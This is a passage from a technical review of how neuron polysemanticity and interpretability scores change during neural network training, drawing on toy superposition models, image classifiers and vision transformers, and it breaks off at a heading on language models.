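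An average over neurons doesn't show changes that cancel out. If one neuron goes from three features to one while another goes from one to three, the mean stays at two. Recording each neuron's score at every checkpoint does show these changes, and it takes little space, since 2,048 neurons at 100 checkpoints come to about 205,000 numbers. But following single neurons requires a more accurate score than following the average. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, an older measure of image similarity. When they averaged over all the neurons in each network and compared networks, the two measures agreed with human judgement almost equally well. For single neurons, the correlation with human judgement dropped from 0.80 with DreamSim to 0.50 with LPIPS. A score that noisy may be good enough for the average, but much of the change in any one neuron's score would be error.

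## Evidence from small networks whose features are known

Researchers choose the features in a synthetic task, so they can check a polysemanticity score against them. They also know whether the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. They can therefore use synthetic tasks to learn what makes a score rise or fall, but not how common each cause is in networks trained on photographs or text.

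### Features that share a dimension

The pentagon demonstration described earlier comes from the best-known synthetic task. Elhage and colleagues generate inputs $x$ that are simply lists of $n$ feature strengths. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values, $h = Wx$, and then tries to rebuild it:

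$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The column $\mathbf{W}_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$. If only one feature is present, at full strength, and the bias $b$ is zero, the errors add up to

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|\mathbf{W}_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}_j)^2$$

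The first sum shrinks as the network gives more features a direction of length 1. The second measures the interference between features. Because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, two features that point in opposite directions don't interfere as long as they never occur together. This is why the trained networks often arrange features in opposite pairs.

A neuron-by-neuron score would be meaningless here. The hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so rotating all the directions together changes every neuron's responses and leaves $W^\top W$, and therefore the output, exactly as it was. Elhage and colleagues score the features instead. The dimensionality of feature $i$ is

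$$D_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{W}_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{\mathbf{W}}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{W}}_i$ is $\mathbf{W}_i$ rescaled to length 1. The denominator measures how many features share the direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, a corner of a pentagon 2/5, and a feature the network hasn't learned 0.

Elhage and colleagues followed these values through the training of one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places instead of drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly as they did so, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. In another network, with six features in three dimensions, training went through distinct stages, each a simple geometric rearrangement. Elhage and colleagues suspect that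 the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. They did not have room to investigate whether networks use superposition from the start or only later, when fitting in more features. *Spectral Superposition*, a theoretical paper from 2026, explains why training settles where it does by showing that arrangements using the layer's full capacity are stable end points.

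The average of $D_i$ could stay the same through such a rearrangement. When a network packs its features efficiently, the dimensionalities add up to roughly the number of hidden dimensions, whatever the arrangement. In the five-feature demonstration, the network trained on dense features represents two features separately, with dimensionalities of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. At 80% sparsity there are four values of 1/2 and a zero, and the pentagon, in which all five features overlap, has five values of 2/5. The average is 0.4 in all three cases.

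To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes the neurons' axes special. Their network had five neurons and ten features of declining importance. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, all five neurons were monosemantic. When each was present in 20–50% of inputs, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the other two neurons together encoded three more. At 5–8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and the network represented eight features. The more polysemantic networks therefore represented more features. However, these were finished networks, each the best of 1,000 attempts, so they show which arrangements suit the task but not how a typical network reaches its arrangement during training.

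### Polysemantic neurons when there are neurons to spare

In these examples neurons become polysemantic because there are too few neurons for the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that this is not the only possible cause. The clearest counterexample is in *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023), where a network with at least as many neurons as features still developed polysemantic neurons.

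Their network resembles the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but every input contains exactly one feature, and training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. This is called an L1 penalty, and it encourages the network to use few neurons for each input. Let $\mathbf{W}_i$ now be the list of weights from feature $i$ to the $m$ neurons. Apart from constant factors, training changes it at the rate

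$$\frac{d\mathbf{W}_i}{dt} = (1 - \|\mathbf{W}_i\|^2)\,\mathbf{W}_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}_j)\,\mathbf{W}_j - \lambda\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{W}_i)$$

The first term strengthens the feature, the second pushes it away from features it interferes with, and the third is the penalty. Polysemantic neurons then arise in three steps.

1. **Random start.** Each feature begins with small random weights to all the neurons. By chance, one neuron has the largest weight.
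2. **Competition.** The first term makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights larger than $\lambda / (1 - \|\mathbf{W}_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink towards zero. As the small weights disappear, the length of $\mathbf{W}_i$ gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates more weights. After a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, only one neuron is left, usually the one that started with the largest weight.
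3. **Collision.** Two features may end up with the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the larger weight drives out the smaller. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and nothing separates them. The neuron might end up with a weight of +1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes.

The expected number of collisions follows from simple counting. Two given features have the same favourite neuron with probability $1/m$, and their weights have opposite signs half of the time. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the network should end up with about

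$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula fairly closely. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the small end of the range and 4 at the large end. Getting the expected number down to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 for every feature.

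These networks are also a good test of the score $P$, Plettscher's count of the features a neuron responds to. If the network with 256 features and 256 neurons has 64 neurons with two features each, 128 with one each and 64 with none, the average $P$ is 1, the same as for a perfectly monosemantic network. Leaving out the empty neurons raises the average to 1.33, showing that there are collisions. The monosemanticity ratio that inspired $P$ would not detect them with or without the empty neurons, because it ignores negative activations and would treat the dog-and-aeroplane neuron as a pure dog neuron.

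The average $P$ would also fall during training, from around 70 to 1. It starts that high because every neuron initially has random weights to all 256 features. Nearly all of the fall comes from the competition in step 2, and it would look much the same whether or not the final network contained collisions.

A commenter on the original post objected that the result probably depends on the training data. No two features ever occur together in that data, so sharing a neuron does not harm the network. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared in the same input, their contributions would cancel and the network would lose both. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough and training lasted long enough. The authors agreed that the assumption matters but said it was fairly realistic, because most pairs of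 unrelated features rarely occur together. They also agreed that it would be worth measuring how the number of collisions depends on how often features occur together.

The commenter also doubted that the L1 penalty was necessary, since collisions don't add to the loss without it. The authors replied that without the penalty every neuron would respond to every feature, but the hidden layer would have no special axes, so it would make little sense to ask what a single neuron represents. The commenter accepted this. The penalty probably also helps to make collisions permanent. Moving a feature from a shared neuron to an empty one requires passing through states in which both neurons are active. If the feature keeps its length of 1 during the move, the sum of its absolute weights rises from 1 to as much as 1.41, which increases the penalty.

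In a later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, as the penalty can.

### Scores measured after every epoch

Unlike these two projects, Plettscher tracked an average neuron score through training, in six synthetic tasks. The thesis is mainly about pruning (removing neurons from a trained network), but it also reports the average of $P$ by epoch before any pruning.

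Plettscher generates each task with two auxiliary networks. The first has random weights. Its hidden neurons serve as the true features, and its output is the answer that the network under study must learn to predict. The second compresses the features into a shorter list, which becomes the input. In the first task, 32 features, each absent from 60–80% of examples, are compressed into 10 inputs, and the answer consists of two numbers. The network under study has hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons. Its average $P$ fell by about 2% over 50 epochs of training on 3,200 examples.

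That task and the second are linear, meaning their networks have no nonlinear function. The other four use ReLU. Plettscher also repeated the training with dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden neurons at each step.

| Task | Features | Inputs | Hidden layers | Average $P$ without dropout | Average $P$ with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | 10 | 128, 32 | Falls about 2% | Falls |
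| Linear 2 | 64 | 10 | 256, 64, 64 | Falls, then rises slightly | Not reported |
| Nonlinear 1 | 16 | 5 | 64, 16, 16 | Falls | Falls |
| Nonlinear 2 | 32 | 10 | 128, 32 | Rises | Rises |
| Nonlinear 3 | 64 | 10 | 256, 64, 64 | Rises about 6% | Falls about 19% |
| Nonlinear 4 | 128 | 10 | 512, 128, 128 | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |

Plettscher concludes that training often reduces polysemanticity until it settles at a stable level, and suggests further work to find out whether this is general. The table only weakly supports "often", because without dropout the score falls in two tasks, rises in two and changes direction in two. Plettscher also finds that dropout mostly doesn't affect the direction of change, but in the third nonlinear task dropout reverses it.

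The changes are also small compared with the noise. Each curve appears to come from a single training run, so there is no direct measure of how much the result would vary with a different random seed, but the pruning experiments give a rough idea. In the second linear task, Plettscher pruned the network by various amounts and retrained it each time. Removing 18% of the weights instead of 16% changed the final score by about 7%. There's no obvious reason for such a small difference in size to matter that much, so most of the 7% is probably chance. A fall of 2% or a rise of 6% in one run is therefore not much evidence of a real change.

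A deeper problem is that these networks had little opportunity to become monosemantic. Plettscher made the hidden layers wide so that every feature could have its own neuron, but the features are compressed before they reach the network, and extra neurons can't undo that. In the linear tasks, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the same ten inputs, so its list of sensitivities to the features is a combination of ten fixed lists. At most ten features could each have a neuron that responds to nothing else, however long the training. The final error in the first task, about 0.6, suggests how much information is missing. Given how Plettscher generates the answers, their variance should be roughly 0.8, so the network explains about a quarter of it.

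The tasks also did little to reward separating the features. Each network has to predict two numbers, and each number is a mix of many features. In the linear tasks, a network could do this with neurons that mix the features in the same proportions as those numbers do. The experiments show that an average score can drift up or down during ordinary training, but they aren't a good test of whether networks become more monosemantic when the task rewards it.

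### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, designed a task that does reward monosemanticity. In their main experiment, each input belongs to one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has a mean, which is a direction in the input space that identifies the cluster, and a second direction that determines the answer. The network must identify an input's cluster and apply the right rule without being given cluster labels. It has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons.

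They call a neuron specialised if at least 90% of the length of its weight vector lies in the plane formed by one cluster's two directions. This is a property of the weights, so they measure separately whether the neuron stays quiet for other clusters. If $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $c$ is the cluster it specialises in, the monosemanticity score is

$$M_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{r} \mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid r]}$$

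The numerator is the neuron's mean squared activation, or activation energy, on inputs from its own cluster, and the denominator is the sum of this quantity over all 25 clusters. A neuron that fires equally for every cluster scores 0.04, and one that fires for only one cluster scores 1. Because the score is based on clusters rather than features, a neuron that combines a cluster's mean with its predictive direction can have an $M_j$ of 1 while responding to two directions in the input, so its $P$ could be as high as 2.

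Abedsoltan and colleagues apply these measures only to neurons that matter to the output. They define a neuron's importance as the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight, with a slightly different formula for the gated functions described below. They keep the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. The number they keep depends heavily on the nonlinear function. Two of the four functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU, are gated: each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages. In these columns, a neuron counts as monosemantic if it is specialised and $M_j$ is above 1/2.

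| Function | Active neurons | Specialised, % of active | $M_j > 1/2$, % of specialised | Monosemantic, % of active | Monosemantic, % of all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 | 10 | 9.8 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 | 36 | 3.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 96 | 42 | 4.2 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 72 | 41 | 2.5 |

The ReLU network looks by far the least monosemantic among active neurons, but it has the most monosemantic neurons, about 400 compared with 100 to 170 in the others. The ranking depends on whether the percentage is calculated over active neurons only or also includes the thousands below the cut-off. (The last column counts those neurons as not monosemantic, although the published scores don't cover them.) If many neurons became unimportant during training, the percentage among active neurons could rise simply because fewer neurons were counted.

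The cut-off for the active set is reasonable, although the network makes some use of the excluded neurons. When Abedsoltan and colleagues deleted these roughly 200 ReLU neurons, which together had only 0.1% of the importance, the test error rose from 0.054 to 0.085. Retraining just the output weights brought it back to 0.054, so the remaining neurons contained nearly all the information the network needed.

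Specialisation is very unlikely to be due to chance. For each trained network, the team randomised the directions of the active neurons' weights 5,000 times, without changing how much weight was devoted to identifying clusters and how much to predicting answers. Almost no randomised neuron reached the 90% threshold. However, the amount of monosemanticity depends on the data. In a second task, with 50 clusters whose directions were not at right angles, 22% of active ReLU neurons specialised, and 99.5% of those had $M_j$ above 1/2.

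The evidence about when neurons specialise comes from a theorem about a two-layer ReLU network with very small initial weights, trained on unlimited data in which every cluster follows the same kind of rule. Early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero, every neuron's weights turn almost entirely into the plane of a single cluster. At this stage the neurons barely affect one another, and each turns towards the direction in which its activation best correlates with the answer. A balance between two clusters is unstable, so a slight lean towards one grows. A neuron's random starting direction determines which cluster it ends up with, and all clusters are equally likely. With 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to cover them all with 99% probability.

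Chance and amplification also drive the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues found, but the neurons in their network compete for each feature, so two features can end up on one neuron. In this theorem the clusters compete for each neuron, so a neuron ends up with one cluster, though several neurons may specialise in the same one. Whether early training makes neurons more or less monosemantic can therefore depend on which kind of competition the task and the penalty create.

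In the theorem, every neuron specialises early, but in the main experiment only 16% of the active ReLU neurons were specialised at the end. Perhaps most of them specialised early and lost it later, in which case an average score would rise and then fall. Or perhaps most never specialised, because the theorem's assumptions are too far from the experiment, which used limited data and several kinds of rule. Scores from successive checkpoints would show which happened, but Abedsoltan and colleagues report them only for the checkpoint with the lowest validation error.

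### Too little training can look like superposition

Researchers usually explain the arrangement of features in a toy network by what the task favours. That explanation works only if training has run long enough to reach the favoured arrangement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes calculations of the best arrangement from experiments that show what training reached. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, encountered this difference while reproducing the results of *Toy Models of Superposition*.

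One of Bal's settings had 20 equally important features and 20 hidden units, enough for every feature to have its own dimension, so the correct result was no superposition at any sparsity. He classed a feature as dedicated if its dimensionality was above 0.9 and as superposed if it was between 0.1 and 0.9. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features were superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. When he trained these networks for 8,000 steps, every feature became dedicated and the loss fell to almost zero with all three random seeds.

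At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature appears in only one input in a hundred, so the network has few examples to learn it from. In 8,000 steps at 0.99, a feature appears about as often as in 1,500 steps at 0.95, and the proportions of superposed features are similarly low, at 0% and 8%. After 1,500 steps, the sparser network had more superposition only because it was further behind in learning, so comparing the two settings at that point would wrongly suggest that sparser features cause more superposition even when there is plenty of room.

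The exact figure of 82% should be treated with some caution, because Bal's formula for dimensionality leaves $\mathbf{W}_i$ at its own length in the denominator, while the original rescales it to length 1. Without the rescaling, the formula can give impossible results when features outnumber hidden units. With 40 features in 20 dimensions and no sparsity, his method classes all 40 as dedicated. The missing rescaling also explains why he finds that $D_i$ can equal 1 for a feature the network has practically dropped, whereas the original formula gives such a feature a dimensionality near zero. The main result should still hold, since the two formulas give the same value once every direction has length 1, as in a fully trained network with room for all its features.

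In the network at 0.99, the scores improved between steps 1,500 and 8,000 because the features became easier to separate. Someone who stopped at step 1,500 could wrongly attribute the poor separation to a shortage of neurons. In a real network some features are common and others rare, so a single checkpoint is likely to contain features at very different stages of learning.

Bal's result also bears on the objection to incidental polysemanticity. His features occur independently, and at a sparsity of 0.99 any given pair appears together in only one input in 10,000, yet 8,000 steps were enough to separate all of them. This gives some support to the commenter's prediction that collisions disappear if features sometimes coincide and training lasts long enough. It isn't a direct test, because Bal's network had no L1 penalty to hold features on particular neurons, and he measured the angles between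 features, not what single neurons respond to. A direct test would let features sometimes coincide in the network of Lecomte and colleagues, keep the penalty, and count the polysemantic neurons at successive checkpoints.

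## Evidence from image networks measured during training

Researchers can track a score over the training of an image network and look at what activates the neurons, but they can't check the score against known features. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of its neurons before training and after every epoch.

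### A jump in the first epoch, then a long decline

The untrained network scored above the chance level of 0.5. Its average rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch and then fell for the rest of training. The project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), describes the fall as monotonic. The team also scored 835 fully trained networks, whose averages ranged from roughly 0.80 to 0.91. After one epoch, long before it was a good classifier, this network had a higher average than any of them.

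Most of the first-epoch rise came from the later layers, while the early layers didn't improve at all. This makes sense if early layers need little training to be interpretable. They receive the image almost directly, so even random weights can respond to a colour or an edge. A late layer of an untrained network receives an input that dozens of random layers have already scrambled.

Untrained networks already score above the chance level of 0.5, which shows that the MIS is a poor measure of how many features a neuron responds to. A neuron with random weights responds a little to nearly everything, so it is extremely polysemantic by a measure like $P$, but the images that excite it most can still look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the untrained neurons depended heavily on colour, and a program that compares images can pass the test by matching colours. A fair null baseline for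 the MIS is therefore the untrained network's score rather than 0.5.

The curve also reflects only the extremes of each neuron's behaviour. Each neuron's 20 tasks use the 200 images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least, out of more than a million.

### Do simple detectors give way to complex ones?

Zimmermann and colleagues say they have no definite explanation for the decline, but they hypothesize that the network can improve fastest early in training by learning very simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes. These help because they are weakly correlated with certain classes; blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. People find such detectors easy to understand. Later, they suggest, the network replaces these with more complex detectors that are harder to decode.

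As evidence, the researchers show the images that most and least activate five neurons after the first epoch and after the last. The early images share easily recognised visual properties, and the late ones have a less obvious theme. However, the researchers chose these neurons because their MIS had dropped a lot, which almost guarantees that the late images look less alike. The examples therefore illustrate the decline but don't explain it, and in particular don't show whether a neuron now detects one complicated feature or several simple ones. Clustering the late images would help, because several simple features should produce several tight groups.

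The MIS may respond to polysemanticity. Within a network, wider layers tend to have a higher MIS, as one would expect if narrow layers force features to share neurons. However, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that other properties, such as depth, may vary with width.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) supports the order of learning in the hypothesis. It rates the features of a ResNet-50 by how complex a computation it takes to extract them, and reports that simple features dominate early in training while complex ones emerge gradually. But the complex features need not replace the simple ones. The network could keep both, perhaps on the same neurons, which would make those neurons more polysemantic.

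An older study found no sign of replacement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with a collection of images in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For neuron $k$, let $M_k$ be the region of an image where its activation is among its highest 0.5% over the whole collection, and let $L_c$ be the region labelled with concept $c$. The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over the images:

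$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Network Dissection counts a neuron as a detector for a concept if the image regions where the neuron is highly active overlap enough with the regions labeled with that concept, meaning their intersection over union exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the neuron gets only the best-matching label. The method then counts how many different concepts have a detector. This count can't reveal polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds to two concepts is counted under only one. One neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

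Bau and colleagues tracked the count in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, as it learned to recognise places. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. With 256 images per step and 2.4 million images in the dataset, that is just over one epoch, so the first major gains came at about the same point in both studies. The researchers trained the network for 2.4 million steps, or about 256 epochs, and found no evidence that neurons moved from one category of concept to another. For example, neurons didn't become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors.

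The two accounts may be compatible, because the labels didn't cover simple shapes. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the classifier InceptionV3 that responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. Network Dissection has no label for a dark-eyed circle, so it would have missed the middle stage. Still, if most neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer had started as colour or texture detectors, Bau and colleagues should have noticed. Their result is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, at least in that layer.

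### The correlation with accuracy

After the first epoch, the MIS fell as accuracy rose, so the two had a strong negative correlation. This says little about whether one affects the other. Within a single training run, anything that keeps growing will correlate negatively with a falling score, including the amount of electricity used. The hundred checkpoints are also much weaker evidence than a hundred separate networks would be, since each is only a slightly altered copy of the one before. (Class selectivity in ResNet-50s also peaks early in training, and later experiments tested whether that peak matters.)

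The comparison of 835 finished networks avoids the problem of time, and it also shows a negative correlation between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy, of −0.54, or −0.59 if calculated from ranks. (These values are printed with the plot, while the paper's text gives −0.5 and −0.55.) GoogLeNet, with 69% accuracy, had an average MIS of 0.908, while one of the most accurate networks, with 88%, had 0.864. A correlation of −0.54 means that accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in the score.

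But these networks differ in many other ways, including architecture and training data, and some of these differences affect the MIS directly. For example, neurons in normalisation layers, which rescale the activations passing through a network, generally score lower than neurons in convolutional layers. If more accurate networks tend to use different kinds of layers, accuracy and MIS could be correlated even if making a given network more accurate did not change its neurons' MIS.

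The decline during training and the differences between finished networks may not have the same cause. The most interpretable neurons score about 0.95 in nearly every finished network, and most of the difference in averages comes from the least interpretable ones. Some networks have a separate group of neurons that score only slightly above 0.5. So a low average can come from a minority of neurons whose images share no visible theme. The hypothesis about training instead predicts a more general shift from simple to complex features. To find out whether the decline during training also comes from a minority of neurons, one would have to compare the whole distribution of scores at successive epochs.

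Neither correlation shows that interpretable neurons make a network less accurate. To test that, researchers have to make neurons more or less selective and measure the effect on accuracy.

### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy over 400 epochs

Dreyer and colleagues tracked several SemanticLens scores, which should help to separate complex features from mixed ones. They trained four networks for 400 epochs on a small part of ImageNet. (They give the number of classes as 26, but they list 37.) They scored the neurons in the layer before the output, using each neuron's 50 most activating images. Besides clarity and polysemanticity, they measured redundancy. If $\mathbf{u}_k$ is the average embedding of neuron $k$'s images and $m$ is the number of neurons, then

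$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} \max_{j \neq k} \cos(\mathbf{u}_k, \mathbf{u}_j)$$

This measure compares each neuron with the one most similar to it, so a high value means that many neurons have a near-duplicate. The published scores start at epoch 39 and continue every 40 epochs, stopping at epoch 199 for ResNet50. All values in the table are percentages.

| Network | Epochs | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
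|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 39 to 399 | 45.7 → 43.3 | 91.5 → 92.2 | 85.3 → 82.4 |
| ResNet50 | 39 to 199 | 51.2 → 46.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 91.6 → 88.4 |
| VGG-13 | 39 to 399 | 42.2 → 42.7 | 83.1 → 82.9 | 82.8 → 81.3 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 39 to 399 | 36.4 → 33.8 | 84.1 → 85.0 | 82.0 → 76.7 |

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that longer training reduces redundancy and clarity, and they take the lower clarity as a sign that more complex concepts are forming. They also conclude that the scores change most in the first 100 epochs, but in ResNet34 more than half of the recorded fall in both scores came after epoch 119.

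Other experiments in the same paper give some indication of how much the scores vary by chance. They include these four networks after 100 epochs, apparently with identical settings. Across four results for each network, clarity varied by at most 0.7 points and polysemanticity by at most 0.5, except in ResNet50, where they varied by 3.4 and 1.1. Redundancy varied by at most 0.8 in any network. Some of these results may be averages over several runs, in which case single runs would vary more.

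By that standard, the fall in redundancy is probably real in all four networks. The fall in clarity is probably real in ResNet34 and the VGG-13 with batch normalisation, but less certain in ResNet50. Polysemanticity did not change in a consistent direction across the networks. It rose by less than a point in two networks and hardly changed in a third. In ResNet50 it went from 88.6 to 90.1, 88.3, 89.2 and then 85.9, so the overall fall depends on the last measurement. Any effect of longer training is also small compared with the effect a change in the training objective can have. When Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty on activations, ResNet34's polysemanticity fell from 91.5 to 67.0.

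In ResNet34, the images that excited a typical neuron became less alike but didn't split much more sharply into two groups. This is weak evidence that features became more complex rather than that neurons took on additional features. It is weak because the polysemanticity score had little room to rise. A score of 92% means that the two groups of images have a similarity of only 0.08, so the embedding model already represents them as almost unrelated.

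In the table, clarity fell only in the networks with batch normalisation, which both ResNets use. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activations to a standard range during training. Bau and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the number of concepts with a detector in AlexNet, and suggested that it helps the network rotate its axes during training. They had already tested a rotation by replacing the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the mixtures contained the same information.

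Four networks are too few to establish that batch normalisation causes the decline in clarity. But the ResNet-50 used for the MIS curve also has batch normalisation, so it would be worth training a network without it to check whether the MIS still falls. If the MIS didn't fall, the decline might depend more on how features align with neurons than on how complex the features are.

### Why better-trained networks can look clearer

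Dreyer and colleagues point out that the fall in clarity conflicts with another of their results. Among finished networks trained on all of ImageNet, they found that those trained more extensively had clearer neurons. For example, they compared two versions of ResNet50. The less trained, less accurate version used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop, while the more extensively trained version had a concept specific to the Komondor.

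They suggest that overfitting might explain the conflict. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't help with new ones. This is more likely when it trains on a small part of ImageNet than on the whole dataset, where networks are more likely to learn concepts that generalise.

The MIS curve is evidence against this explanation, because the score also fell on the full ImageNet while accuracy was still improving. The MIS and clarity are different measures, but both depend on how similar a neuron's top images look. A simpler possibility is that something other than the amount of training differed between the two finished ResNets' training recipes and raised clarity, even if clarity fell during each run.

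The experiments also cover different parts of training. With around 1,300 images per class, 40 epochs on the small dataset amount to between 1.4 and 1.9 million images, slightly more than one epoch of the full ImageNet. The SemanticLens measurements therefore begin around the point where the MIS peaked in the other experiment. If clarity also rose steeply at the start, these measurements would not show it.

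### Comparing neurons from different epochs

Park and colleagues developed ConceptEvo, a method for comparing what neurons respond to at different epochs and in different networks. It places all the neurons in one space in three steps.

1. Find the 10 images that most excite each neuron in a fully trained network, and give neurons that share many images nearby positions.
2. Give each image a position such that the average position of a neuron's images is close to the position of the neuron itself.
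3. Place any other neuron, from any epoch or network, at the average position of its own top images.

The researchers tested the result with 260 people. Each person saw images for six neurons, usually five from the same region of the space and one chosen at random. They then picked the ones that seemed to belong together. People did this nearly as well when the neurons came from different networks and epochs as when they all came from one fully trained network.

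The method is much less useful for measuring polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds to dogs and wheels is placed between the dog neurons and the wheel neurons, possibly next to a neuron with a single, unrelated meaning. The space does show how varied the neurons are as a group. Park and colleagues measure this variety with differential entropy, which is higher when the neurons are more spread out and can be negative. In a well-trained VGG16, the entropy rose from 1.10 at epoch 0 to 1.90 at epoch 5, 2.06 at epoch 21 and 2.09 at epoch 207. This agrees with the falling redundancy that Dreyer and colleagues found, since neurons with fewer near-duplicates should be more spread out.

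Park and colleagues trained another VGG16 with a learning rate five times too high. Entropy fell from 1.48 to −1.80 between epochs 12 and 13, and accuracy collapsed. Almost every neuron in the last convolutional layer responded mainly to image backgrounds. A layer in which every neuron detects backgrounds could look quite monosemantic, so someone who looked only at an average polysemanticity score might have mistaken this failure for an improvement.

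Park and colleagues also removed dropout from a VGG16 to make it overfit, and measured how far its neurons moved through the space as training accuracy rose. Its neurons moved 7% less than those of the well-trained network while accuracy went from about 25% to 50%, and 39% less from 50% to 75%. An overfitted network can apparently improve on its training images with smaller changes in what its neurons respond to, but this doesn't show whether those changes make the neurons less clear.

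ConceptEvo tests whether changes in neurons affect accuracy, which the studies that only track a score do not. For each of 100 classes, the researchers estimated how much each neuron's change between two epochs had helped the network recognise that class. They then reset groups of neurons in the later network to their activations from the earlier epoch. Accuracy fell most when they reset the quarter of neurons with the most helpful changes, and sometimes rose when they reset the least helpful quarter.

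This is good evidence that some neurons change in ways the network relies on. It doesn't show that the important changes are in polysemanticity, because reverting a neuron undoes every change in its responses, including changes in their overall strength. The later layers have also adapted to the new activations, so some of the damage may come from a mismatch between those layers and the reverted neuron. A more direct test would compare neurons that had lost a feature with neurons that had gained one.

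### Features that move between layers

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) tracks features instead of neurons in vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer at each checkpoint they examined. To find a feature in another layer or at another epoch, they looked for one that ranks the same images in a similar order. They also applied the original autoencoder directly to the other layer's activations, and kept whichever method gave the better match.

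Järve and colleagues say that a feature migrates if it becomes easiest to detect in a different layer during training. They found that most migration happens early and that features move towards earlier layers more often than towards later ones. They also found that later layers settle sooner than early ones, and that the size of the dataset made little difference to most of their measures of migration. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* similarly reports that important features in a ResNet-50 become accessible at earlier layers as training goes on.

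The matching method probably makes features look somewhat more persistent than they are. It picks the best of many possible matches, which favours high similarities even by chance. Järve and colleagues also count a match as present if it is more than half as strong as that feature's best match outside its starting point, so a feature with only weak matches can still appear to persist.

Migration makes scores averaged over one layer, such as those Dreyer and colleagues reported, harder to interpret. Suppose a feature becomes available several layers earlier, and neurons in the later layer stop responding to it. Those that responded to this feature and one other now respond only to the other, so the later layer's average polysemanticity falls. The earlier layer may have become more polysemantic by the same amount. Scoring every layer at every checkpoint would reveal the shift.

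## Evidence from language models measured at saved checkpoints

Language models have many more public checkpoints than image networks. Pythia's developers released 154 from a single training run, including one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on, according to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026). But text has no counterpart to ImageNet's labels, so researchers have to define the features themselves. They can treat each token as a feature, collect sentences that contain a chosen concept, or use embeddings to group tokens with similar meanings.

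### One word with two meanings

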